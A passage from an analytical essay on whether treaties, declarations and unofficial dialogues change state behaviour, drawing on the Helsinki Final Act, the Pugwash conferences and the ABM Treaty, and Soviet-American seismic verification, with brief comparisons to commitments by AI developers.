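Critics can use an agreed text to judge a government's conduct. It is easier to establish whether a government let a particular woman join her husband abroad, as it had promised to consider doing, than whether that government is decent. A text can also remain in use after the leaders who signed it are gone. By the time the third follow-up meeting to the Helsinki Final Act opened in Vienna in 1986, the leaders who had signed the act for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and West Germany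 had all left office or died, but their successors still had to discuss the same clauses.

### Do states keep their promises, or promise little?

All this matters less if governments ignore what they sign. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally mean to comply. They admit that this is an assumption and that nobody can test it by counting, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They reason that states help to write the texts they sign, so the texts usually suit them fairly well. Reconsidering every promise would also take time and staff that governments don't have, and an official who proposes breaking a rule has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy.

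Chayes and Chayes cite the Reagan administration's missile defence programme as an example. The administration badly wanted weapons in space that the 1972 treaty restricted. Congress insisted on the stricter reading of the treaty, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against it. The treaty therefore constrained people who would have preferred to be rid of it. But the unit's detailed rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar assurances from Moscow.

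When states fall short of a treaty's terms, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, weak capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% needs a law, regulations and inspectors, and then power stations and drivers have to change what they do. The remedy is more often help and clarification than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut music budgets attends concerts in two districts and counts the wrong notes. The district that has cut its rehearsals makes no more mistakes than the other, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less practice chose easier music. States also choose what to commit to, so a high rate of compliance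 may show only that they promised little.

Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 unit a year to a state, and cheating would gain it 1 unit before the others noticed. The threat of suspending the agreement for a year is just enough to deter cheating. A deeper agreement might be worth 3 units a year, but cheating might gain 12, so the suspension would have to last four years. In their own model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A punishment lasting two periods can sustain a cut of 5%, but even an endless one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

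Their history supports this up to a point. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of strategic nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so both sides could comply and still build much of what they had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required real restraint, and Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret. Ambiguity and weak capacity cannot explain all of that, because a limit in tons is clear and a navy that can build a cruiser can build a smaller one.

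For more than twenty years, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as international rules allowed. After 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost all complied. Anyone can see whether a ship has the tanks, which fits Chayes and Chayes's argument for clear and transparent rules. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to that penalty. Because inspection became easier just as the penalty became heavier, this case cannot settle the dispute.

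To test the two views against each other, a researcher would have to record what each signatory was doing before it signed, identify the clauses that would be a burden to it, and check whether it kept them. If Chayes and Chayes are right, signatories should keep even burdensome promises when the wording is clear and they have the means. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance should fall as promises become more demanding, unless the penalties rise too. It would also help to know the reasons for each breach, since Chayes and Chayes's explanation would not cover a state that knew exactly what it had promised and could have done it. Even then, as Simmons warns, it would be hard to separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of the purpose that led states to write it.

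The same test works for declarations. Suppose ten AI developers promise to test every new model for a month before release. Nine already do so, and the tenth signs but doesn't start. Compliance is 90%, but the declaration has changed nothing. Suppose instead that only two of the ten were testing beforehand, and three more start because they signed. Compliance is only 50%, but three companies have changed what they do. Since breaking a declaration carries no formal penalty, the theory of Downs and colleagues implies that most declarations will be like the first case. Chayes and Chayes partly defend such texts, arguing that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious work. That is sometimes true, but a critic can fairly ask when the next step is due.

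Both theories are about whether governments keep their promises. But a promise can also have effects when a government deliberately breaks it, as several did after 1975.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war frontiers. West European governments agreed to a conference on condition that its agenda included human rights and contacts between people. Both sides got the clauses they wanted in the Final Act. Western critics thought the Soviet Union had won, because it had gained recognition of the frontiers in return for promises nobody could enforce. The *New York Times* called the Final Act a sell-out, as the historian Floribert Baudet recounts, and a commentator in *Le Monde* called it a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read". The states had also promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs, so a communist government could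 answer any complaint by citing that promise.

But the states had confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights, and each had agreed to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. Kai Hebel, a lecturer interviewed in Leiden University's *Negotiating with the enemy* (2025), says the state newspapers of the Warsaw Pact printed it because the conference had been a Soviet initiative. Some readers ignored it. The writer Martin Šimečka, then living in Czechoslovakia, recalls in Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025) that the newspaper's praise for Soviet diplomacy was reason enough to do so.

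On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other activists met in the apartment of fellow physicist Andrei Sakharov and founded a group to monitor whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Helsinki Final Act. The KGB declared the group illegal three days later. Activists in Ukraine and Lithuania had formed similar groups by the end of the year, and in January 1977 the Charter 77 movement appeared in Czechoslovakia.

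The Moscow group wrote reports on violations and looked for ways to get them to the Belgrade meeting. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Soviet leadership that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat to get governments to use the group's information at the meeting. He added that the KGB was taking steps to end the group's activities. In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile.

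The repression won the activists more support abroad. *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* (Badalassi and Snyder, 2019) describes how the repression led to a network of campaigners in many countries, who worked with sympathetic politicians and diplomats. Western delegations challenged the communist governments at Belgrade, then at Madrid from 1980 and Vienna from 1986, where non-governmental organisations could attend the official discussions for the first time. In 1990 Russia's highest court annulled Orlov's conviction. It held that he had committed no crime by writing letters that criticised officials for failing to comply with international human rights agreements.

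The main historical account is *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Thomas. He argues that the Final Act changed the agenda between East and West and gave opposition movements a common platform, and that it thereby contributed directly to the fall of communism in Europe, alongside other causes.

The timing gives reason for doubt. In 1985, ten years after the signing, the CIA concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016). Bond calls the review meetings of that decade unproductive and says the communist governments began to take their promises seriously only under Gorbachev. Gorbachev may have changed course because the economy was failing, and might have freed the dissidents without any Final Act. Badalassi and Snyder think the Helsinki process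 did influence the end of the Cold War, but acknowledge that some historians disagree.

The Final Act's influence is also hard to separate from that of other texts. Charter 77's founding declaration relied on both the Final Act and two United Nations human rights covenants, which were binding treaties that Czechoslovakia had ratified. The activists used whatever their government had signed, binding or not. The Final Act added wide publicity and scheduled meetings at which foreign governments could ask questions.

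The monitoring groups took their name and purpose from the document, and the KGB complained that they were casting doubt on Soviet sincerity in carrying it out. Whether the groups hastened the end of the Soviet Union is much less certain. Compliance was poor, as Downs and colleagues would expect, because the human rights clauses required a great deal and carried no penalty. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that a state might sign a human rights agreement to please some audience, with little intention of carrying it out. The Soviet leaders seem to have done this without foreseeing that monitoring groups would use the text to hold them to account.

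### Could ties have done the same?

Relationships could hardly have started the process. If Leonid Brezhnev had given President Ford a private assurance about human rights, Orlov would never have heard of it, and even if he had, he could not have quoted it.

Soviet dissidents had also built ties with the West before there was an agreed text. In 1970 Sakharov and two other physicists founded a human rights committee in Moscow, which had contacts with Western organisations. But its members could not cite a document that Brezhnev had signed, and Western governments had no scheduled meeting at which to raise its findings.

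But once the monitoring groups existed, they depended on people they knew. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* points out that the easing of tensions in the early 1970s had already established "habits and means of contact" with the West. Reports from Moscow had to reach a diplomat or a journalist who would take them seriously. Bulgaria's government signed the same text, but the first comparable group there appeared only in 1988. Bulgarian dissidents had fewer friends in the West than those in Moscow or Prague. Bulgaria also had fewer dissidents, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

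The Soviet government sent Orlov to the United States in 1986 as part of a deal that resolved a spy scandal before a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Eight years of appeals to the Final Act had not freed him, but they had probably helped to make him someone the Americans would ask for.

### When the ties are the result

Negotiating a text can also bring people together. The Helsinki process put hundreds of diplomats in meetings for thousands of hours. One Soviet delegate, Lev Mendelevich, used his time in Helsinki to see Pasolini's *Decameron*, which the Soviet bloc had banned. Hebel thinks the slow, frustrating process gave every government a stake in the outcome, so none wanted to be the one to stop it. In *Russia and Europe* (1995), the chief Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Kovalev, described the Final Act's supporters in Moscow as "renovationists" who helped bring the idea of human rights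 into the country. He was writing about his own side of the argument, after it had won. The negotiations may also have attracted officials who were already open to reform.

The best evidence that such ties affect behaviour comes from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, set rules for world trade from 1948. The legal scholar Robert Hudec, quoted by Chayes and Chayes, says that for most of GATT's first decade its meetings were like a reunion of the people who had drafted it. Many of them would have felt its failure as their own, and they were personally embarrassed when their countries broke rules they had helped to write. Drafting the agreement created ties that then helped to enforce it, but only while the same people kept coming to the meetings.

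The United Nations conference on the law of the sea shows how suddenly relationships between negotiators can be disrupted. Its delegates negotiated for more than ten years, long enough for landlocked countries as different as Switzerland, Uganda and Bolivia to form a bloc. In March 1981, just before a session, the new Reagan administration replaced the leaders of the American delegation, and it later refused to sign the convention. Other countries adopted the text without the United States, and it has been in force since 1994.

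## Whether Pugwash changed arms control

The best-known argument that unofficial talks can change a hostile government's policy is based on the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957. In 1964 the Americans brought at least one senior Soviet participant closer to their view that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. There is good evidence of the persuasion, but it is much harder to show that it helped produce the treaty.

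### How the conferences worked

In London in July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. It warned of the hydrogen bomb and urged scientists to "assemble in conference". Two years later, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

A Continuing Committee ran the Pugwash conferences and chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. From 1958 it had nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). A conference usually lasted three to five days. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants argued over papers they had received in advance. The organisers also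 set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged banquets, picnics and walks on the beach.

Each conference also published a statement of its main findings and recommendations. The longest-lasting of these is the Vienna Declaration of September 1958, which took several drafts and runs to six pages on the arms race and the duties of scientists. In the same month the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation until 1973, wrote that holding the meetings mattered as much as what they were about. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, take this remark as a guide to what Pugwash mainly contributed. Rotblat's remark is close to what Cuéllar wrote 65 years later, after Bletchley Park.

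Pugwash was always short of money. Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences, and an Austrian foundation paid for most of the other two. But Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. According to Sachse, the American participants, afraid of looking pro-Soviet, broke with him that summer. After that, the host country's academy of sciences usually paid for the conference, while the national groups had to find money for travel. According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American group thought in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, and in most years it got about half of that.

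Smaller meetings developed alongside the conferences. Working groups became routine in 1961, and study groups on particular subjects began in 1964. The most important offshoot was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of its members, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it met in Moscow at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A few people could argue there for days about a single weapon, which was impossible in a plenary session of 100 or more.

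Western and Soviet scientists in Pugwash had very different relationships with their governments. Rotblat in Britain and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were political outsiders, and officials in both countries distrusted Pugwash. The Soviet members of the Continuing Committee belonged to their country's scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Their government chose them for their reliability, briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. They had less freedom than the Western scientists to criticise official policy, but far better access to the people who made it. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Outside ideas rarely get into a closed, centralised state, but when one does, its supporters need to convince only a few people.

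### The case against missile defence

In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. Some American scientists concluded that such defences would be dangerous even if they worked.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's. The victim could still fire back with 200, which would be a catastrophe for the attacker, so neither side gains by striking first. But if each side also had a defence that could stop 300 warheads, a country that struck first could stop all 200 fired back at it. In a crisis, each government would know that firing first was much safer, and that the other government knew this too.

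The victim could restore the old balance by building more warheads. To get 200 past the defence, it would need 500 to survive the attack, so it would have to start with 2,500 instead of 1,000. If both sides did this, they would have 3,000 more warheads between them and be no safer than before.

This idea seemed strange to many people, since a weapon that only destroys other weapons sounds harmless. It probably seemed even stranger in Moscow. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming, so its generals had little reason to worry about incentives to strike first.

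### From a conference to a treaty

At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, headed the Soviet delegation. Accounts of his views vary, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was noticeably more sympathetic. The evidence comes from two American scientists who met him before and after the change and thought the meetings in between had caused it.

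The plenary session introduced the argument, but most of the persuasion happened in smaller conversations. Those conversations still depended on the conferences, because before 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no opportunity to discuss nuclear policy and few of them knew each other.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, who later worked closely with Soviet scientists, gives the participants' account of what followed in *Arms Control Physics* (1989). In this account, the Americans proposed a treaty to limit missile defences during the 1964 talks, and Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, then helped persuade their government.

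The two men were in a position to do so. A small group made the decision, including the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and the members of an arms control commission. Soviet participants in Pugwash had personal and institutional links to this group, and their superiors in the Academy had better ones. Political leaders also followed the meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the leadership learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a session of Doty's study group. One regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB and may have reported directly to the leadership.

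Soviet leaders took longer to convince. In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, where the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him to accept limits on missile defence. By McNamara's account, Kosygin was furious and replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. Three years after Millionshchikov changed his mind, Kosygin had either not heard or not accepted the scientists' argument.

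The Soviet government agreed in 1968 to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. A month before they opened, Pugwash met in the Soviet resort of Sochi. The agenda, which survives in the archive file *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*, included a freeze on offensive and defensive systems. The official negotiations then took two and a half years and needed a back channel between Henry Kissinger, by then national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Under the treaty of May 1972, each country could defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one site each.

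### How much of this was Pugwash?

In the ABM case, American scientists had worked out the argument at home and came to the meetings to convince the Soviet side of it. The case therefore does not support the claim, often made by advocates of Track II, that people who are free of official positions can think of solutions that officials miss.

There is strong evidence that they succeeded with some of the Soviet scientists. Besides the two Americans' testimony about Millionshchikov, there is a 1983 letter from a committee of Soviet scientists to the Federation of American Scientists. In it, the committee recalled how American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists that missile defence would be futile and counterproductive. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, a Physics Today article by the federation's chairman at the time, describes the letter. The committee had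 a motive for saying this, because it wanted American help against President Reagan's new missile defence programme, but it had no obvious reason to flatter the Americans by inventing a debt to them.

It is less certain that the Soviet scientists needed Pugwash to change their minds. They could read American journals, and some of their colleagues came to oppose missile defence without attending a conference. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in July 1967 in favour of a joint halt to missile defences. But Sakharov was an unusually independent thinker, and American articles mostly discussed whether defences were good for the United States, which would hardly reassure a Soviet reader. At Pugwash an American could explain why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and return to the subject at the next meeting.

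It helped that the Soviet participants had known some of these Americans for years, because the argument could easily have been a trick. An American who told Soviet scientists not to defend Moscow might simply have wanted Moscow undefended. The Soviet participants could also see that the Americans were saying the same thing at home. Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe, for example, published a widely read attack on the American programme in 1968. In Kydd's terms, opposing one's own government's weapons is a more convincing signal than advising a rival, because a deceiver would have to risk weakening their own country's defences.

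The weakest link is between the scientists and the Soviet leaders. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista 1999) makes the fullest case for that link, using Russian archives and interviews. It points out that the scientists were prestigious and well connected, had opportunities to speak up at important moments, and were promoting the concern about stability when Soviet leaders began to express it. It concludes that networks like Pugwash sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet policy. But there is very little direct evidence of scientists appealing to Brezhnev or Kosygin about stability. An interviewer's notes from 1994 (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*) record that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope. Soviet diplomats may also have talked about stability because they knew Americans liked to hear it.

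Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, so the Soviets might have given up little by accepting a limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) emphasises that governments can also use arms control to compete. If Soviet leaders expected the Americans to build the better defence, they had a selfish reason to stop both countries from building one.

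Whether the scientists' argument mattered depends on how much faith the leaders still had in missile defence. If all their advisers had told them it would not work, they could have given it up without caring about stability. If some still thought it might work, as Evangelista believes, a wish for better relations would probably not have been enough to make them give it up, and the scientists' argument could have been decisive. The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either account.

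If the two are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the leaders needed the argument. The other two figures are pure guesses: an 80% chance that they needed to hear it from their own scientists rather than from McNamara, and a 75% chance that those scientists would not have taken it up without Pugwash. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of a 30% chance that Pugwash made the difference. Even that may be too high, because a leadership that still liked missile defence might have traded it away during the negotiations for something it wanted more.

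People who call the treaty an achievement of Pugwash are claiming too much. Some of them also accept that the leaders might well have signed anyway, which contradicts their claim. But a 30% chance that Pugwash made the difference to a treaty between superpowers would be very good value. At $50,000 a year, the American group would have cost $750,000 over the 15 years to 1972, not counting what the other countries spent.

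### What the case can and cannot teach

Researchers who choose Pugwash because a treaty followed cannot learn from it how often dialogues work. Choosing it for its size and length instead doesn't fully avoid this problem, because its reputation owes a lot to the treaty. But a single case can still show how a dialogue exerts influence, and how large the effect could be when everything goes well.

Several conditions helped the talks. The Soviet participants had access to power that few people in Track II talks have. They met the same Americans several times a year in private, where they could change their minds without an audience. The leaders they advised also already wanted an agreement. Organisers can arrange frequent meetings and try to recruit well-connected people, but they can hardly make leaders want an agreement.

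The trust that formed at Pugwash also seems to have stayed among the scientists. There is no sign that either government used the meetings to tell the other about its missile defence plans, or that American officials trusted the Kremlin more because Doty trusted Millionshchikov. For the persuasion to work, Soviet leaders only had to trust their own scientists, which is how influence works in Haas's theory of epistemic communities.

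The treaty prevented little in the short run. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country was close to building a defence that could stop a full attack. But the treaty was part of the first major agreement between the two countries to limit their strategic weapons, and it made later talks easier because each side now knew what the other claimed to believe about nuclear strategy. The scientists' advice was also sensible in 1964, when nobody could be sure that missile defence would disappoint.

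### The test ban, Vietnam and Gorbachev

Besides the ABM Treaty, admirers of Pugwash usually credit it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Karnofsky reports that a review of the literature on Pugwash by the historian Paul Rubinson cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave the conferences direct credit. Their testimony is useful, but some people moved between the negotiations and Pugwash, so they were partly crediting their own work.

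Pugwash's clearest contribution concerned underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors on Soviet soil and so reduce the need for visits. By December the Soviet government was officially proposing such stations. This is better evidence that ideas passed from the scientists to governments than anything in the ABM case, because the official position followed a dated proposal within three months.

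Yet the black boxes did not settle the argument over inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year because he believed, from a private conversation between negotiators, that the Americans would accept about that many. The American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev felt cheated, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so the proposal that can be traced most clearly to Pugwash dealt with a problem the treaty avoided.

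Other unofficial contacts may have mattered more to the treaty. The magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, and Kraft and Sachse cite recent historical research on his role. He needed only the two leaders' trust, not a network of scientists.

The Vietnam channel, which American officials code-named Pennsylvania, was closer to this kind of work. In June 1967 Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and occasional government consultant, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris and discussed the war with the French microbiologist Herbert Marcovitch. Marcovitch thought his friend Raymond Aubrac might be able to reach the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. Ho had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946 and was godfather to one of his children.

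Aubrac and Marcovitch travelled to Hanoi in July. They saw Ho and talked at length with his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who told them that negotiations could begin if the Americans stopped bombing, even without announcing it. Kissinger passed this on to Washington. In August Johnson's government offered to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive talks. But American aircraft heavily bombed targets in and around Hanoi just before the message was due, and North Vietnam refused to let the two Frenchmen return. They continued to exchange messages through a North Vietnamese diplomat in Paris until October, when he declined to see them again.

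Readers can check the participants' accounts against American government papers, since published, that follow the exchange almost message by message. The papers show that the channel was real but failed. Johnson made a version of the August offer public that September, and official talks opened in Paris the following May, after he had cut back the bombing. The exchange may have helped each side understand the other's terms, but there is little evidence that it made the talks happen sooner.

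Pugwash made it possible for Kissinger and Marcovitch to talk, but access to Hanoi came through a family friendship eleven years older than the first Pugwash conference. Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" during both the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but also finds limits to what the forum could do. In this case, American bombing undid much of the scientists' work within weeks.

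The claim about Mikhail Gorbachev rests on the least evidence of the three. In a review quoted by Karnofsky, Rubinson writes that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views against nuclear weapons. Rubinson names two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgy Arbatov and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. Velikhov certainly attended the conferences and advised Gorbachev. But Gorbachev was praising an elderly campaigner's life's work to his face, so the remark is weak evidence of what shaped his views, and it has reached most readers at third hand.

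Several forums can also claim to have influenced the same adviser. According to the notes of the 1994 conversation with Evangelista, Arbatov stressed the importance of Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, who had led a separate international commission on security that included Arbatov. Pugwash and Palme's commission cannot both take full credit for what Arbatov told Gorbachev.

### Why historians are cautious

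For decades most of what people knew about Pugwash came from its own members. Rotblat published histories of the conferences in 1967 and 1972, while he was running them. Kraft and Sachse observe that insiders established the basic story in such accounts and emphasized what they saw as successes. Rotblat's books are still valuable for lists of participants and the texts of statements, which he had little reason to distort, but they are a poor guide to what foreign ministries did after reading those statements.

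Outsiders have also struggled to establish whether Pugwash changed arms control. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the privacy of the meetings and the lack of an institutional archive among the obstacles. The Continuing Committee kept cursory minutes and preferred to discuss anything sensitive in person or by telephone. Much of what historians know about its inner workings comes from the papers Rotblat left to an archive in Cambridge, so even independent research often reflects his perspective.

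Some historians have responded by asking different questions. Kraft and Sachse want to move away from influence "narrowly defined" and suggest that Pugwash's survival is a sign that it was useful. That is reasonable for historians studying scientists in the Cold War, but it doesn't show whether a forum changes policy, because organisations can survive on habit and prestige. The Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash shared with Rotblat in 1995 is also weak evidence, since the prize committee had no better access to Soviet archives than anyone else. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on Pugwash in the twenty-first century, write of its "modest impact on world politics".

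Harsher critics see Pugwash as a tool of Soviet policy. The Soviet government did hope to use it for propaganda, especially in the early years, and tried to control what its delegates said. Sakharov, by then in internal exile, wrote in a 1982 letter to a Pugwash anniversary meeting in Canada that the Soviet delegates behaved like "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". The letter did not reach the West until months after the meeting.

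Sakharov was describing Pugwash after a quarter of a century, when relations between the superpowers were very bad. The Soviet delegation of the mid-1960s seems to have had more freedom. In 1967, Soviet members disagreed with one another in front of foreigners, which well-disciplined functionaries would not do. Kraft and Sachse describe the meetings as "both a bridge and a battleground", where national posturing was constant. The Western leaders knew that the Soviet government wanted to exploit them, and accepted this so that they could reach it.

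Soviet control of the delegates may even have helped the argument about missile defence reach the Soviet government, because a government that sends delegates abroad to spread its views and questions them when they return also hears what the foreigners said.

### An argument and a treaty

In the ABM case, ties mattered because scientists used them to bring an argument into a closed state, and two governments eventually turned that argument into a treaty. The friendships could not have replaced the treaty, because however well Doty and Millionshchikov understood each other, neither could decide how many interceptors his country might build or bind the next government to that number. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union would have wanted such a treaty without someone in Moscow to argue for it.

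Millionshchikov and Artsimovich both died in 1973, a year after the ABM Treaty was signed. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. The lawyers who checked Reagan's missile defence tests against it did not need to know how the idea of limiting such defences had reached Moscow. The network of scientists also outlived the two men. In 1983 the Soviet committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling what American physicists had taught an older generation of Soviet scientists about missile defence and asking whether the Americans had changed their minds.

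## Joint science, and trust without measurement

The Soviet scientists who wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983 received a reply, and their chairman, Yevgeny Velikhov, built on the contacts that followed. In 1986 he brought American seismologists to the area around the main Soviet nuclear test site. The seismologists' instruments let outsiders check part of what Soviet officials said. In the same years the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was asking Soviet contacts about an outbreak of anthrax, but he had no way to check their answers, which were false.

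### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov met the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had chaired the American federation when the letter arrived. As von Hippel recalls, Velikhov suggested that a private organisation might like to verify that the Soviet Union was not testing.

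The two men already knew each other. Velikhov ran the Soviet fusion programme and had often visited the plasma laboratory at Princeton, von Hippel's university. He wore a Princeton tie when he first welcomed von Hippel to Moscow. He had also accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and become a close adviser to him.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been working independently on a similar idea. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), he proposed it at a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel organised in Moscow in May 1986. Two other Western groups attended, the US Geological Survey and an international association of parliamentarians. The Survey was unlikely to get the Reagan administration's permission, and the association would act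 only if the United States joined the halt, which left the NRDC as the only candidate.

Cochran presented the plan on 22 May. By 28 May Velikhov had his government's approval, and he signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind. The NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, and DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration helped speed up the American permits. The seismologists set up their first station on 9 July. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan.

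Velikhov later told von Hippel that many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, disliked the project when he briefed them on it. Gorbachev wondered afterwards whether to let it go ahead, and Velikhov answered that the Americans were "already here". But in a 1997 interview that Russian Peace and Democracy published, Velikhov said he had discussed the idea beforehand with Gorbachev and with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, and had permission. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev approved the plan and then wavered. Either way, the most important relationship was probably Velikhov's with Gorbachev, which no international forum had created.

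### What the instruments could tell

Distant stations could already detect quite small underground explosions. In 1979 instruments in Norway picked up a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, in the middle of an earthquake in the Pacific. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

A country can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting it off in a large cavity, which muffles the explosion. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a talk that draws on a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that a cavity weakens low-frequency vibrations about 70 times but high-frequency ones only about 7 times. A muffled 5-kiloton test would therefore look like an ordinary explosion of 70 tons at low frequencies and 700 tons at high ones. High-frequency vibrations fade with distance, so detecting them requires stations on the other side's territory. The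 congressional study concluded that instruments outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons, and that most experts thought a good network inside it could monitor tests down to about 5 kilotons.

The new stations helped to show whether such a network would work. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, reported that the early data fitted the network's assumptions: that seismologists could find quiet sites and that the rock would carry high-frequency vibrations well.

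But the Soviet government did not let the three stations record its own nuclear tests. After it resumed testing in February 1987, an officer flew to each station a few days before every explosion to shut down and seal the instruments. Restarting them was slow, and by April they had been off for about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm to the science, because the purpose was to show that seismologists could detect a secret test, and the shutdowns gave the NRDC advance notice of the tests that weren't secret. Still, a host who can shut off the instruments can limit what visitors learn, and so can a company that lets outsiders test its AI model.

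The stations also had a bearing on a dispute about cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and both countries said they were observing it although neither had ratified it. From 1981 to 1990 the US government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union repeatedly of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the accusation to a faulty correction. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield with a formula of this kind:

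magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + a correction for the local rock

American experts had worked out A and B mostly from explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The real American values were secret, but suppose that B is 0.8 and that the Kazakh rock adds 0.4 to the magnitude. Without a correction, a test would look 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, times its real size, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470. With half the correction, it would still look like about 270. In 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended about half the correction that the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

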